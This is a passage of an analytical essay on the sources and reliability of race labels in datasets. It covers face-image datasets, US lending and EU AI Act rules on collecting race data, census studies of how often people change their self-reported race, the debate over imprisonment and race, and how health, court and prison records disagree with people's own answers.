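Developers who photograph people with their consent can ask them their race, but often choose not to. For example, *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes Sony's FHIBE, which contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The people in the images agreed to take part, received payment and can withdraw. They reported their own age, pronouns, nationality, ancestry and physical features.

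A question about which world region someone's ancestors came from can work in 81 countries, but American or Brazilian race categories can't be used across all of them. The answers aren't race labels, though. Someone with ancestors from Egypt could truthfully choose Africa, and an auditor who took that answer to mean Black would usually be wrong. Meta's Casual Conversations, another dataset of paid volunteers, also has no race label. Participants gave their own age and gender, and annotators judged their skin tone.

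In most face datasets with a race column, annotators assigned the labels. For *FairFace*, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2021) collected 108,501 photographs, mainly from Flickr, and asked three online workers to place each face in one of seven categories. They accepted a label if at least two workers agreed. If all three disagreed, they asked three more, and they discarded the photograph if there was still no majority. The labels record observed race, since nobody asked the people in the photographs how they identify. The procedure also removes the faces that are hardest to categorise, so a classifier tested on the rest may appear more accurate than it would be on the public.

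Many face datasets use only four categories: East Asian, South Asian, White and Black. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, point out that none of these clearly fits people from the Middle East, and that datasets with the same category names can apply them differently. Leila would have no obvious category in a four-category dataset. FairFace has a Middle Eastern category, but its annotators might still label her Latino, as strangers usually do.

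Developers use models to label race in very large datasets. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled almost 200 million appearances of people in about 108 million images, from a collection that developers use to train image models. They first searched the captions for words related to seven racial or ethnic categories. Three existing models labelled a sample of 7 million images, and the researchers kept only those on which all three agreed. They trained a new classifier on 25,000 images per category, plus 25,000 that the three models had called unclear, and used it to label everyone else. Two people checked 648 of the results, and the classifier agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other.

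Girrbach and colleagues call their labels "perceived" and say the labels don't show how anyone identifies. Such labels can still be useful. Bogen distinguishes tests of how a system treats real people from tests of how it represents them. An observer's judgement is the natural measure of whether an image generator mostly draws White doctors, since there is nobody to ask. But to test whether face recognition works for people who call themselves Black, the tester needs those people's own answers about their race.

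### Who may ask about race in US lending

Mortgage lenders have race labels because US law requires them to ask applicants about their race. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, forbids lenders from asking for most other consumer credit, including credit cards and car loans. FDIC's *V-7 Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2024), a federal manual for bank examiners, explains that a lender may not ask about an applicant's race unless an exception applies. The regulation still requires lenders to collect race for certain home loans, according to eCFR's *§ 1002.1 Authority, scope and purpose*, the official online text as of June 2026.

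The ban makes it harder for a lender to discriminate deliberately, but it also leaves a credit card company without labels for checking its model. The Federal Reserve (2003), which wrote the regulation at the time, added an exception that lets a lender collect race data for a privileged "self-test" of whether it is obeying the law. The privilege limits how far regulators and people suing the lender can obtain the results. Lenders without labels often infer race from names and addresses.

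Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes that took effect on 21 July 2026, none of which lifts the ban on asking about race. One ends liability for disparate impact, which is when a policy harms one group more than another without a good business reason, even if nobody intended it. Lenders now have less legal reason to look for such differences. Another restricts special purpose credit programmes, which lenders can create for disadvantaged groups. Lenders are allowed to ask about race for these programmes, so the change probably also reduces the number of labels.

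Civil rights and community groups are challenging the changes in court. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced a lawsuit by the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association on 29 October. It is the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The CFPB has also narrowed a separate rule on collecting small business loan data, according to KPMG (2026). Mortgages are therefore likely to remain the main source of public US lending data that include applicants' self-reported race.

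### Sensitive data in the European Union

EU data protection law treats racial or ethnic origin as a special category of personal data, which organisations may process only under specific exceptions, such as explicit consent. The EU's AI Act added an exception for bias testing, but at first it covered only developers of high-risk systems, such as systems that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness.

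The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) widened this exception in July 2026. A new Article 4a also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and developers and users of other AI systems. They may process race data only if it is strictly necessary for finding and correcting bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. They must restrict and document access, keep the data from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities had asked for the strict necessity test when they reviewed the proposal.

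Article 4a of the EU AI Act already permits testing, but the duty to test high-risk systems comes later. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that most requirements for these systems will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. For other systems, Article 4a doesn't require testing. A company that has never asked its customers about race still has to ask them or find another source of labels.

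Because of its conditions, Article 4a is unlikely to lead to public datasets like Adult. A company that relies on it can't pass the labels to outside researchers, and after deleting them it can't recheck how it coded them. A separate proposal would loosen EU rules on using personal data to train AI, but it was not yet law in late 2026. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that member states agreed their position on it on 21 October.

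### Datasets by source of label

| Dataset | Who supplied the label | Choices | Is "self-reported" accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | The rater | Race or ethnicity, with original answers kept | Yes |
| FHIBE | The person in the image | Ancestry, not race | Yes, but for ancestry |
| Florida voter file | Normally the person registering | One list that includes Hispanic | Mostly |
| UFPR-PEs | The candidate, possibly through a party official | Five Brazilian census categories | Mostly |
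| US mortgage data | The applicant, or the lender if the applicant refuses in person | Detailed for applicants, broad for lenders | Only where the lender did not rely on observation or surname |
| UCI Adult | One member of the household | Five races, without Hispanic origin | For some people |
| MIMIC | The patient, a relative or a clerk | Many local categories | Unknown for any one patient |
| CheXpert | The patient, a relative or a clerk | Separate race and ethnicity columns | Unknown for any one patient |
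| COMPAS data | The sheriff's office, by an unknown method | Six categories, including Hispanic | No evidence that it is |
| FairFace | Online workers looking at photographs | Seven categories | No |
| LAION-400M annotations | A model trained on other models' labels | Seven categories and "unclear" | No |

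## Whether people give the same answer twice

People who choose their own race label might choose a different one if asked again. Researchers can measure this by comparing the same people's answers in two surveys. In *America's Churning Races*, Liebler, Rastogi and colleagues (2014) linked the 2000 and 2010 census records of about 162 million people, more than half the US population. For 9.8 million of them, or 6.1%, the two records gave a different race or Hispanic origin.

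Non-Hispanic people who had ticked only White, only Black or only Asian seldom changed their answers. Answers to the question about Hispanic origin were also fairly stable. American Indians, Pacific Islanders and people who had ticked several races changed their answers far more often, as did Hispanic people on the race question. *Use of race, ethnicity, and ancestry data in health research* reports an extreme case from the same data, in which only 10% of the non-Hispanic people who ticked both American Indian and Pacific Islander in 2000 ticked the same two boxes in 2010.

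Most of this movement doesn't show up in published census totals, because many of the groups gained about as many people as they lost. The people in the linked records are not a representative sample, and Liebler and colleagues could not tell which member of a household had filled in the form. If a mother answered for her son in 2000 and he answered for himself in 2010, a difference between the records may only mean that they disagree about his race.

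### Telling lasting change from error

Some of the 9.8 million had probably come to see themselves differently. Others may have seen themselves as before but answered differently because of the setting or because one answer had become more useful to them. There must also have been some response error, with people ticking the wrong box or scanners misreading their forms. The time between the two answers can help separate these causes.

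Suppose a form has only two boxes, and each answer has a probability e of being wrong, independently of the other. A person's two answers differ if exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability

e(1 − e) + (1 − e)e = 2e(1 − e)

Setting this equal to 0.06 gives an e of about 0.031. So if 3% of answers are wrong each time, 6% of people will seem to have changed race even though nobody has.

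Error of this kind does not grow with the gap between surveys, but real change does. Write d for 2e(1 − e), and p(t) for the share of people whose correct answer has changed after t years. The share whose recorded answers differ is then

D(t) = d + p(t)(1 − 2d)

The last factor is slightly less than one because an error sometimes hides a real change. If d is 6% and another 0.5% of people permanently change their answer each year, the recorded answers will differ for 6.4% of people after one year and 10.4% after ten. A researcher can therefore ask the question again after a few months and compare the result with the ten-year figure.

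The US Census Bureau reinterviews a sample of households soon after each census. Liebler and colleagues report that 4% of people gave a different race in the 1990 reinterview, 8% in 2000 and 6% in 2010. The 2010 figure is about the same as the 6.1% of linked people whose answers changed over the whole decade. The comparison is rough, because the linked people were unrepresentative and the 6.1% also includes changes in Hispanic origin. Still, it suggests there was little lasting change in the population as a whole.

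The other changes need not have been mistakes. Leila could reasonably tick Asian one year and White the next. If she were equally likely to tick either, her answers would differ half the time, however long the gap. If 12% of people were like her and everyone else always gave the same answer, discordance would also be 6%. The test can detect lasting change, but it can't distinguish carelessness from a choice between two reasonable answers.

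Differences between groups seem to favour the second explanation. In a survey later in 2000, the Census Bureau tried to reach the same people who had filled in the census form. Among White, Black and Asian respondents, 97% to 98% gave the same answer again, but only about 40% of people who had ticked several races did.

But small groups can look unstable just because a few people from larger groups are counted in them by mistake. If 20 out of 1,000 people mean to tick two races, and 1% of the other 980 tick a second box by accident, the multiracial group will have about 30 people, and a third of them will probably not be in it at the next survey. The low consistency figure for multiracial people may partly reflect mistakes by people who are not multiracial.

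### Why answers changed in England and Wales

The Office for National Statistics, the UK's statistics agency, links the records of a 1% sample of people in England and Wales from one census to the next. *The stability of ethnic identity in England and Wales 2001–2011* (Simpson, Jivraj and Warren, 2016) compared the records of 419,455 people who appeared in both the 2001 and 2011 censuses. In 2011, 4.0% were recorded in a different ethnic group than in 2001, twice the share that changed between 1991 and 2001.

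Again, the majority group was the most stable. The category stayed the same for 98.8% of White British people, 92% of Pakistani people, 81% of Black Caribbean people and 59% of people in the White and Asian category. Most people who left the White and Asian category moved to White British, another mixed category or one of the Asian categories. All of these are plausible answers for someone with one White and one Asian parent, and random errors would have spread people across more categories.

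Simpson and colleagues estimated how much of the change came from each cause.

| Reason the recorded category changed | Share of all changes |
|---|---|
| The question changed | 10–15% |
| The person left the question blank and the agency filled it in | 19% |
| Error in processing the form | 2.6% |
| The agency coded written answers differently | About 0.5% |
| Someone else answered for the person | 10–15% |
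| The person's identity changed | 5–10% |
| More than one category suited the person | 38–53% |

The estimate for missing answers is among the most reliable, because the census agency marks every answer it fills in. Its software copies the answer from a similar household, usually nearby. Simpson and colleagues compared the copied answers for 2011 with what the same people had reported in 2001. The two answers matched for 97% of White British people, 54% of Indian people and 8% of people in the mixed categories. A developer who can identify which labels were filled in this way should at least repeat any analysis without them.

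The figure for processing errors looks wrong. The agency estimated that processing errors affected 1.4% of answers in 2001 and 1.2% in 2011. Simpson and colleagues added the two rates and treated the sum, 2.6%, as a share of changes, but it is closer to a share of people. If every error had moved someone to another category, 2.6% of people would have changed category for this reason alone, about two thirds of the 4.0% who changed for any reason.

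That can't be right either, since only 1.2% of White British people, who made up most of the sample, changed category. Presumably many of the errors left people in the same category. The true share could still be well above 2.6%, and any increase would reduce the figure in the last row of the table, which is what remained after Simpson and colleagues subtracted everything else.

An error on a form can look like a change of identity. About a quarter of the people recorded as White Irish in 2001 were in a different category in 2011, nearly all of them in White British. The 2001 form had printed "British" and "Irish" on the same row, with a tick box between the two words. Just over half of those who moved to White British were born outside Ireland and Northern Ireland and described their national identity only as English, Scottish, Welsh or British. Many of them had probably meant to tick "British"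 in 2001.

Two to five months after the 2011 census, interviewers asked a sample of people the same question again. Among those who had answered the census themselves, 4.3% gave a different answer, slightly more than the 4.0% who changed their answer over the ten years between censuses. A labour survey asked people the 2001 question and then, within a year, the 2011 question. With answers grouped into nine broader categories, 2.5% of people changed category in that survey, also slightly more than the 2.2% who did so between the censuses.

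Simpson and colleagues conclude that lasting changes of identity are rare. They estimate that these make up 5–10% of all changes, or between one person in 500 and one in 250 over the decade. The general conclusion is convincing, but the estimate is closer to a judgement than a measurement. Most people had answered the census on a form, whereas the follow-up interviews were face to face, and the number of mixed answers doubled. If talking to an interviewer changed many answers, the short-term figure is too high to serve as a baseline, and the estimate could miss some lasting change. A fairer test would have used the census form both times.

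In most minority groups, people born in the UK were less likely to keep the same category than those born elsewhere. Among people recorded as White Irish in 2001, 90% of those born in Ireland kept the category, compared with 46% of those born in the UK. Simpson and colleagues therefore expect answers to become less stable as the country grows more diverse. Young people in the mixed categories, however, kept their category more often than older people did.

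### Settings and incentives

In a US survey of adolescents in 1994–95, 12% gave a different race at home from the one they gave at school. Few of them could have changed identity between the two interviews. Some may have answered with a parent or classmates in mind, and others may have had two suitable answers and chosen differently each time. A dataset of school records could therefore label a teenager differently from a dataset of home interviews, even though both labels were self-reported.

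The layout of a form can have a similar effect. In England and Wales, the Chinese box moved from the final heading, "Chinese or other ethnic group", in 2001 to the Asian heading in 2011. More than half of the people in the leftover category under the old heading in 2001 were recorded as "Other Asian" in 2011. Many of them probably had origins in eastern Asia and followed the Chinese box to its new heading. Wording matters too. PopData's *Code Switch* describes a Hispanic origin question in the 1970 US census so confusing that many Hispanic people did not identify themselves as Hispanic, while many non-Hispanic people did.

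If people change their answers because of incentives rather than by mistake, they should move mainly towards the category that brings a benefit, starting when the benefit does. Some Indigenous communities are increasingly concerned about outsiders who claim Indigenous heritage to obtain resources or opportunities. In the past, some Americans instead "passed" as members of a higher-status group.

Brazilian politicians are a promising group for studying whether incentives affect how people report their race. The categories stay the same from one election to the next, so new options can't explain why some politicians change their answers. A changed answer alone doesn't prove that a politician responded to quotas or public funding. Stronger evidence would be a rise in changes towards the favoured categories just after a funding rule took effect, without a similar rise in the other direction.

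A steady shift in one direction can also reflect a real change in how people see themselves. Carolyn Liebler and Timothy Ortyl studied about a million people who first reported being American Indian in the 2000 census. But that was also the first US census to let people choose more than one race, so some of them may have seen themselves as American Indian for years without a way to report it alongside another race.

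Chen and Li (2025), in *Changing self-identification among immigrants in the United States*, looked for changes in racial self-identification among immigrants who had arrived in the same year. Deaths and departures should shrink each group over time, so if a racial category within a group grows, people must have moved into that category. Chen and Li found large increases in multiracial White categories and in write-in categories. But their data run from 2000 to 2021, and the Census Bureau's 2020 coding changes could produce the same increases without anyone changing their answer.

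### The dispute over imprisonment and race

The most contested claim about changing race labels is that a person's social or economic circumstances can alter them. Saperstein and Penner argued in *Racial Fluidity and Inequality in the United States* (2012) that losing a job, falling into poverty or going to prison makes Americans more likely to be seen and to identify as Black, and less likely to be seen or to identify as White. If so, race is partly a result of the inequalities that researchers use it to explain.

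One survey followed 12,686 people from 1979, when they were aged 14 to 21, and measured race in two ways. In 17 of the survey years, interviewers recorded each person as White, Black or other, usually at the end of the interview. This observed race changed at least once for more than 20% of the people. The respondents reported their own race only in 1979 and 2002. In 1979 they chose from 28 origins, and in 2002 from five races, with a separate question about Hispanic origin.

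Two groups of sociologists published objections in 2016. Rory Kramer, Robert DeFina and Lance Hannon argued that random error could produce the whole pattern. They treated people's own answers from 2002 as correct for both years, then randomly switched 1.6% of the 1979 answers between Black and not Black, matching the share that had changed in the real data. Imprisonment and unemployment still seemed to affect race, although the simulation included no such effect.

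Gullickson's *Racial Fluidity, Social Status, and Measurement Error* shows why with a simpler simulation, whose code is public. Imagine 9,000 people in an advantaged group with 10% unemployment, and 1,000 in a disadvantaged group with 20%. Nobody ever changes group, but each survey records 1% of people in the wrong one.

About 100 people will seem to leave the disadvantaged group between the surveys. Around 90 of them belonged to the advantaged group all along, but the first survey recorded them wrongly. Unemployment among the apparent leavers is therefore about 11%, compared with 20% among those who stay. An analyst would conclude that having a job helps people leave the disadvantaged group. In Gullickson's simulations, unemployment seemed to raise the odds of being in that group by about 49% on average, although the true effect was zero.

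Saperstein and Penner replied in *Still Searching for a True Race?* (2016) that their critics had added errors to only one of the two race measures. Saperstein and Penner spread the same number of errors across both and ran the simulation 1,000 times. They also simulated errors in the interviewers' records. The table shows their results for imprisonment. A positive number means that people who had been imprisoned had higher odds of receiving that label.

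| Label | Estimate from the survey | Average estimate from random error alone | Simulations with a larger effect than the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person calls themselves Black | 0.27 | 0.22 | 44% |
| Person calls themselves White | −0.55 | −0.30 | 5% |
| Interviewer records Black | 0.32 | 0.30 | 43% |
| Interviewer records White | −0.33 | −0.28 | 7% |

Saperstein and Penner correctly conclude that the critique does not show error to be the only explanation, but their own results weaken their claim more than this suggests. In their simulations, random error alone produces almost all of the estimated effect of imprisonment on whether interviewers record someone as Black, and most of the effect on whether they record someone as White. The simulations assume that every observed change was an error, so they show the most that error could explain. The unemployment results support Saperstein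 and Penner better where people described themselves, because random error matched the survey's estimates in only 2% to 4% of simulations.

Second, they removed changes that looked like mistakes. They dropped a record of "other" if interviewers had recorded the same person as White in the two interviews before and the two after. Such cases made up about 22% of year-to-year changes, and the results without them were similar. This removes isolated mistakes but keeps people whom interviewers repeatedly moved back and forth between categories.

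A better remedy is a fixed-effects model, which compares each person only with themselves at another time. In Gullickson's simulation, this removed almost all of the false effect. When Saperstein and Penner applied it to the real data, the estimated effect of past imprisonment on whether interviewers recorded someone as White shrank from −0.043 to −0.008, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The estimated effect on whether people called themselves White shrank from −0.087 to −0.047, which chance would rarely produce. The evidence that imprisonment changes self-reported race is therefore stronger than the evidence that it changes what interviewers record, although the self-report evidence depends on comparing answers to two different questions.

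The second group of critics, Richard Alba, Noura Insolera and Scarlett Lindeman, argued that few people's race changes. According to a summary by the Russell Sage Foundation, they found very little change among non-Hispanic Black and White people. Saperstein and Penner's figures are largely consistent with this. The race that interviewers recorded changed at least once for 87% of people who had reported Hispanic origin in 1979, but for only 8% of everyone else. The interviewers had no Hispanic option and had to choose White, Black or other.

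The remaining effect of imprisonment on self-reported race also comes mostly from a minority of respondents. Among people with American Indian, Hispanic or mixed origins, the estimated effect on calling themselves White was −0.152. Among everyone else it was −0.007, again indistinguishable from chance. Saperstein and Penner reply that a person's status can slightly alter the probability of each label even if the label never changes. That may be true, but a survey that stores only the final label can't show it directly.

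Some of the disagreement is about what counts as error. Gullickson argues that an answer is wrong only if the record differs from what the person meant at the time, so a Hispanic person who switches between "White" and "other" has made no mistake. That definition is reasonable, but if people switch for reasons unrelated to their status, their answers still create the same false association as a clerk's typing errors would.

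Experiments provide better evidence that status affects observed race. Jonathan Freeman, working with Saperstein, Penner and others, showed participants the same faces in either a business suit or a janitor's coveralls. The clothes affected which race participants chose. Even when participants labelled a face White, they moved the mouse closer to the "Black" box on the way if the person wore coveralls. These results don't show that prison changes how people identify their own race.

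The best evidence that status affects self-report concerns Hispanic identity. Among people who reported Hispanic origin in 1979, those who had been unemployed for a long time or had received welfare were more likely to report it again in 2002. Random error could also explain this if some people wrongly recorded as Hispanic in 1979 were better off and gave the correct answer later. But Saperstein and Penner found the same pattern among 782 people with a parent or grandfather born in a Spanish-speaking country, whose Hispanic background doesn't depend on the 1979 answer. If more successful people are more likely to stop calling themselves Hispanic, the average income of those who still do will fall even if nobody earns less.

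## How far official records agree with what people report

A clinic or a court usually stores one race label for each person and seldom checks it. Measuring how often these labels differ from people's own answers requires data on the same people from two sources. *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information on population health* (Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues, 2026) linked the health records of 5.86 million Americans, all patients at 1,290 primary care practices between 2010 and 2021, to the answers their households had given in the last three censuses and the American Community Survey.

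The Census Bureau's software linked the records by comparing each patient's Social Security number, name, date of birth, sex and address with a reference file, then replacing these details with an anonymous code that also appears in the bureau's own data. It did not match on race, as doing so would have made the two sources look more alike than they are. Nearly 98% of patients received a code, and the bureau had a race for 94% of those. Ouyang and colleagues left out answers that the bureau had imputed, and in both sources they counted Hispanic people only as Hispanic, whatever their race.

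The health records had no race for 19.3% of the patients. For 8.0% of the remaining 4.72 million, the race in the health records differed from the one in the census data. Among these 4.72 million, the two differed for fewer than 2% of people who were White in the census data, about 14% of those who were Asian and 43% of those who were Pacific Islanders. The health records listed about 12,700 patients as Pacific Islanders, but more than 80% of them were in another group in the census data.

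Among patients whose race in their health record didn't match the census data, two thirds were White in the health record but only 15% were White in the census data.

Health records and census answers agreed least for multiracial people. Of the 127,160 people who were multiracial in at least one source, only 640 (0.5%) were multiracial in both. Nearly all the rest had a single race in their health record, usually one of the races in their census answer. If any shared race counts as a match, the overall mismatch rate falls from 8.0% to 5.4%.

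The clinics may not be responsible for all of these cases. Ouyang and colleagues preferred each person's most recent census answer, and the 2020 coding rules could classify someone as multiracial even if they had ticked only White. A clinic that recorded that person as White would have matched the box they ticked.

### Patients with no label

The health records had no race for 17.7% of patients recorded as White in the census data, 35.2% of those recorded as Asian and 39.1% of those recorded as Pacific Islander. A researcher with only the health records couldn't see this difference, because they don't give those patients' race. Ouyang and colleagues found no relationship across the practices between the share of missing labels and the share of mismatched ones, so having few missing labels doesn't mean a practice's labels are accurate.

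They then calculated how common 50 diagnoses and reasons for visits were in each racial group, first with the health records' labels and then with the census labels. Changing the labels affected the comparison between groups for all 50. For type 2 diabetes, the health records showed a gap of 1.4 percentage points between Pacific Islander and White patients, small enough to be due to chance. With the census labels, the gap was 5.5 points, which chance would rarely produce.

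The census data both replaced labels that did not match and supplied labels for 1.13 million patients who had none. The middle rows of this table show separate estimates of these two effects, based on the group sizes and rates that Ouyang and colleagues report.

| Labels used | Pacific Islander patients with diabetes | White patients with diabetes | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health record, leaving out patients with no label | 13.7% | 12.4% | 1.4 |
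| Health record, with blanks filled from the census data | About 13.6% | About 11.5% | About 2 |
| Census data, leaving out patients with no label in the health record | About 19.6% | About 12.4% | About 7 |
| Census data, all patients | 17.0% | 11.5% | 5.5 |

Most of the change came from replacing labels. More than 20% of the patients labeled Pacific Islander in both sources had a diabetes diagnosis. The much larger number labeled Pacific Islander only in the health records had a lower rate, which pulled the group's average down. Ouyang and colleagues write that the patients with missing labels helped widen the gap. Adding these patients does widen the gap if the analyst keeps the health records' existing labels, but it narrows the gap once the labels come from the census data.

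Only 7.1% of the White patients with no race label had a diabetes diagnosis. Perhaps many of them seldom visited the practice, so staff had fewer chances to ask about race and to diagnose diabetes. An analyst who drops patients without a label would then overestimate how common the diagnosis is.

Another common solution is to put patients with no recorded race in a leftover group. *Population-Based Estimates for the Prevalence of Multiple Sclerosis in the United States* combined people of unknown race with Asian, Native American and multiracial people as "other". In the primary care practices, two thirds of the patients with no recorded race were White, so a leftover group built this way would include White people.

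### How wrong labels get into health records

Official records sometimes contain a staff member's guess at a person's race. At the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former members of the armed forces, staff recorded race by looking at patients until 2003, when the department began asking them. *Transition to the new race/ethnicity data collection standards* (Sohn, Zhang and colleagues, 2006) compared the old and new labels of almost a million patients and found that 95% agreed. The overall figure mostly reflects the 94% of patients who called themselves White or Black and not Hispanic, whom staff usually recorded correctly. The old label matched for only 35% of Asian or Pacific Islander patients and 32% of American Indian or Alaska Native patients, 58% of whom staff had recorded as White.

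Asking patients for their race led to more blank records. The share of the department's patients with no race on file rose from 45% in 2002 to more than 60% in 2004. Part of the increase may have occurred because the system was new. Sohn and colleagues also suspected that multiracial people were more reluctant to answer, because blanks were most common in the West, where many multiracial people live.

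Hospital staff may not ask patients their race, even when told to. Cowden, Drake and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Race and Ethnicity Data in the Pediatric Electronic Health Record*, report that registration staff at their children's hospital in Kansas City sometimes assumed a patient's race to avoid an uncomfortable question.

Guessing is especially risky for children, because a clerk may go by the parent's appearance. *Gaps in the Identification of Child Race and Ethnicity* (Gutman, Lion and colleagues, 2023) reports on a survey of 206 parents in a Florida emergency department. The hospital's record differed from the parent's answer for 79% of children whose race differed from the parent's, and for 18% of the others. But many children in the first group were probably multiracial, and the record was wrong for all 17 multiracial children in the study, so the clerks' view of the parent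 may have had little to do with the errors.

Other errors come from forms that lack an option. Ouyang and colleagues found 125,350 patients who had one race in their health record and several in the census data. About 86% of them came from practices that had more than 1,000 patients and had recorded none as multiracial. Practices of that size very likely had some multiracial patients, so their forms probably allowed only one choice. Similarly, ten practices accounted for 28% of the patients who were Hispanic in the census data but not in their health record.

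*Inter-Observer Agreement on Subjects' Race and Race-Informative Characteristics* describes an earlier study of community clinics in which the agreement between records and patients' own answers ranged from 74% to 95%, mainly because the clinics used different forms. A developer who knows which clinic each row came from can look for categories that never appear in that clinic's rows.

Staff may not record more than one race even when the software allows it. The Florida hospital's software let them select several races, but they usually entered one. In Kansas City, staff had to choose "multiracial" and then type the races into a box. That hospital's records identified only about a third of the children with more than one race or ethnicity. Families described 42 children as American Indian or Alaska Native, alone or with another category, while the records listed six.

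Some of these mismatches come from comparing answers to different questions. The Kansas City survey asked families for any other words they would use to describe the child's heritage, but the hospital's registration questions did not. In Florida, the parents of 16 children answered only "Hispanic" to the survey's combined question. The hospital's system required a separate race, so staff had to enter something the parents hadn't chosen. Gutman and colleagues counted all 16 records as wrong, which made up more than a quarter of the errors in the study.

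Magaña López, Bevans and colleagues (2016), in *Discrepancies in Race and Ethnicity Documentation*, found that 55 Hispanic patients at the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health called themselves White on a research form. The hospital's records listed only seven Hispanic patients as White and most of the others as "other" or "unknown".

*Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems* (Freed, Bogan and colleagues, 2024) compared survey answers from 4,333 parents with their children's records at three health systems in Michigan. The survey form listed each system's own categories. The answers matched the records exactly for between 41% and 78% of children. Merging the categories into five or six broad groups raised the range to between 79% and 88%.

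The three systems offered 6, 17 and 49 racial categories. Most of the remaining difference between them came from missing race entries. Among children who had a race on file, the broad groups matched for 87% to 89% in all three systems, so the longer lists don't seem to have made the broad labels worse. Freed and colleagues conclude that more categories create more room for error, which is plausible for detailed labels.

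Two of the Michigan hospital systems had a Middle Eastern or North African category. At one, 51 parents chose it for their child, but the hospital's records matched that choice for only 8 of the children and listed 33 as White. At the other, the records matched the parent's choice for 35 of 62 children.

For a child, "self-reported" usually means that a parent answered. In Kansas City, when two caregivers were present, they disagreed about the child's race or ethnicity in only 2 of 132 families. Teenagers and caregivers disagreed more often, in 18 of 96 cases, though some differences were slight, such as "Mexican" versus "Hispanic". Another ten teenagers were unsure how to answer.

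A recorded label can also be out of date. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, takes race mainly from applications for a Social Security number (*Racial differences in setting of implantable cardioverter-defibrillator placement in older adults*). Before 1980, the only choices on the application were White, Negro and Other (Finlay, Luh and Mueller-Smith, 2024, *Race and Ethnicity (Mis)measurement in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*). An Asian American who applied in 1960 could still be listed as "Other" in Medicare's files at the age of 80.

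Medicare tried to correct these labels in 1997 by sending a postcard survey to more than 2 million people, and it used the replies to update about 858,500 records, according to *Heterogeneity in mammography use across the nation*. Even so, Sohn and colleagues cite a 2005 study in which Medicare's data correctly identified only 36% of Hispanic people. Few Medicare patients have no race on file (0.2% in the multiple sclerosis study), so the data look complete even where the labels are wrong.

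New race categories can take years to appear in all official records. In 2003, US states began adopting a death certificate that allows more than one race, and the last state adopted it in 2017, according to *Ten Americas*.

### Court and prison records

Police and court staff have less reason than hospital staff to ask people their race. Finlay and colleagues linked court records from ten US states and prison records from fourteen to a composite race label they built from the 2000 and 2010 censuses and Social Security data. The race in the official record differed from the composite label for 17% of people charged with a crime and 10% of prison inmates.

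| Category in the composite label | Same category in court records | Same category in prison records |
|---|---|---|
| White | 95% | 97% |
| Black | 97% | 98% |
| Hispanic | 16% | 67% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 38% | 50% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 28% | 24% |

The courts recorded about 69% of Hispanic defendants as White and 10% as Black. Of the defendants the courts did record as Hispanic, 94% were also Hispanic in the composite. A comparison of Hispanic and White defendants in these records would therefore use a Hispanic group that is accurate but far too small, and a White group that is about 16% Hispanic.

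To find out why, Finlay and colleagues read official guidelines and interviewed seven people who had worked with justice records. The race label usually comes from the arresting officer, whose report goes on to the jail, the prosecutor and the court. Court staff rarely check the label, because using race in a case could be illegal. Correcting it takes formal paperwork, and prosecutors may worry that a change would help the defence argue that police had arrested the wrong person.

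Prisons have a practical reason to record race accurately, because many gangs form along racial lines and staff consider gang membership when they decide where inmates will live. Seven interviews are too few to establish how courts and prisons work across the country, but this account fits the closer agreement between prison records and self-reports. The prison data from five states had no Hispanic category, so those systems couldn't have recorded Hispanic inmates correctly.

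Incorrect links between files could have produced false mismatches, so Finlay and colleagues checked two other comparisons. Recorded sex agreed for at least 98% of people, but this is weak evidence because the linking software uses sex to find matches. Race labels from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, were a better check. The Medicaid records were linked in the same way, and their race labels matched the composite for 91% to 92% of people.

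The rule for building the composite may have raised the 17% figure. When no category was the most common among a person's census and Social Security answers, Hispanic took priority, followed by the smaller racial groups. Someone who had answered White once and Hispanic once was classified as Hispanic, so a court label of White counted as an error. But the same rule applied to prisoners, so it can't easily explain why prisons identified Hispanic people so much better than courts did.

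In Florida, where the defendants in ProPublica's COMPAS dataset lived, courts and prisons recorded only a minority of Hispanic people as Hispanic. ProPublica's labels came from a county sheriff's office, which may have identified Hispanic people more accurately. If it did not, the group that ProPublica called white included many Hispanic defendants.

### Self-report as a gold standard

Self-reported race can differ from one survey to the next, though many studies of record accuracy call self-report the gold standard, and Sohn and colleagues treat it as accurate by definition. Ouyang and colleagues compared people's answers using the Census Bureau's data. Among 270,230 people who answered both the 2020 census and the American Community Survey between 2019 and 2022, 5.1% had a different race or ethnicity in the two. Among 4.84 million people who appeared in more than one census, the figure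 was 7.2%.

Some of this comes from changes in coding, changes in who answered for the household, and people's own reasons for answering differently. Even a clinic that asked every patient and recorded every answer perfectly would probably disagree with the census data for several percent of them, so the 8.0% mismatch is not the share of health records that are wrong. For this reason, Ouyang and colleagues avoid calling the census answers correct.

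Ouyang and colleagues suggest that about 3 percentage points of the 8% mismatch in the health records may come from procedures such as restrictive forms, and about 5 from people changing their answers. Their evidence is that the mismatch falls to 5.4% when any shared race counts as a match, which is close to the 5.1% mismatch between the survey and the census. But they seem to have counted partial matches this way only for the health records. If they had done the same for the survey and census answers, the 5.1% would probably have fallen, and more of the 8% would be attributed to the clinics. They also accept that the two kinds of disagreement may barely overlap.

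A better test would count how often health records differ from census answers, using only people who gave the same answer in two censuses. The clinic would have caused most of those mismatches. The bureau's linked data could support such a study.

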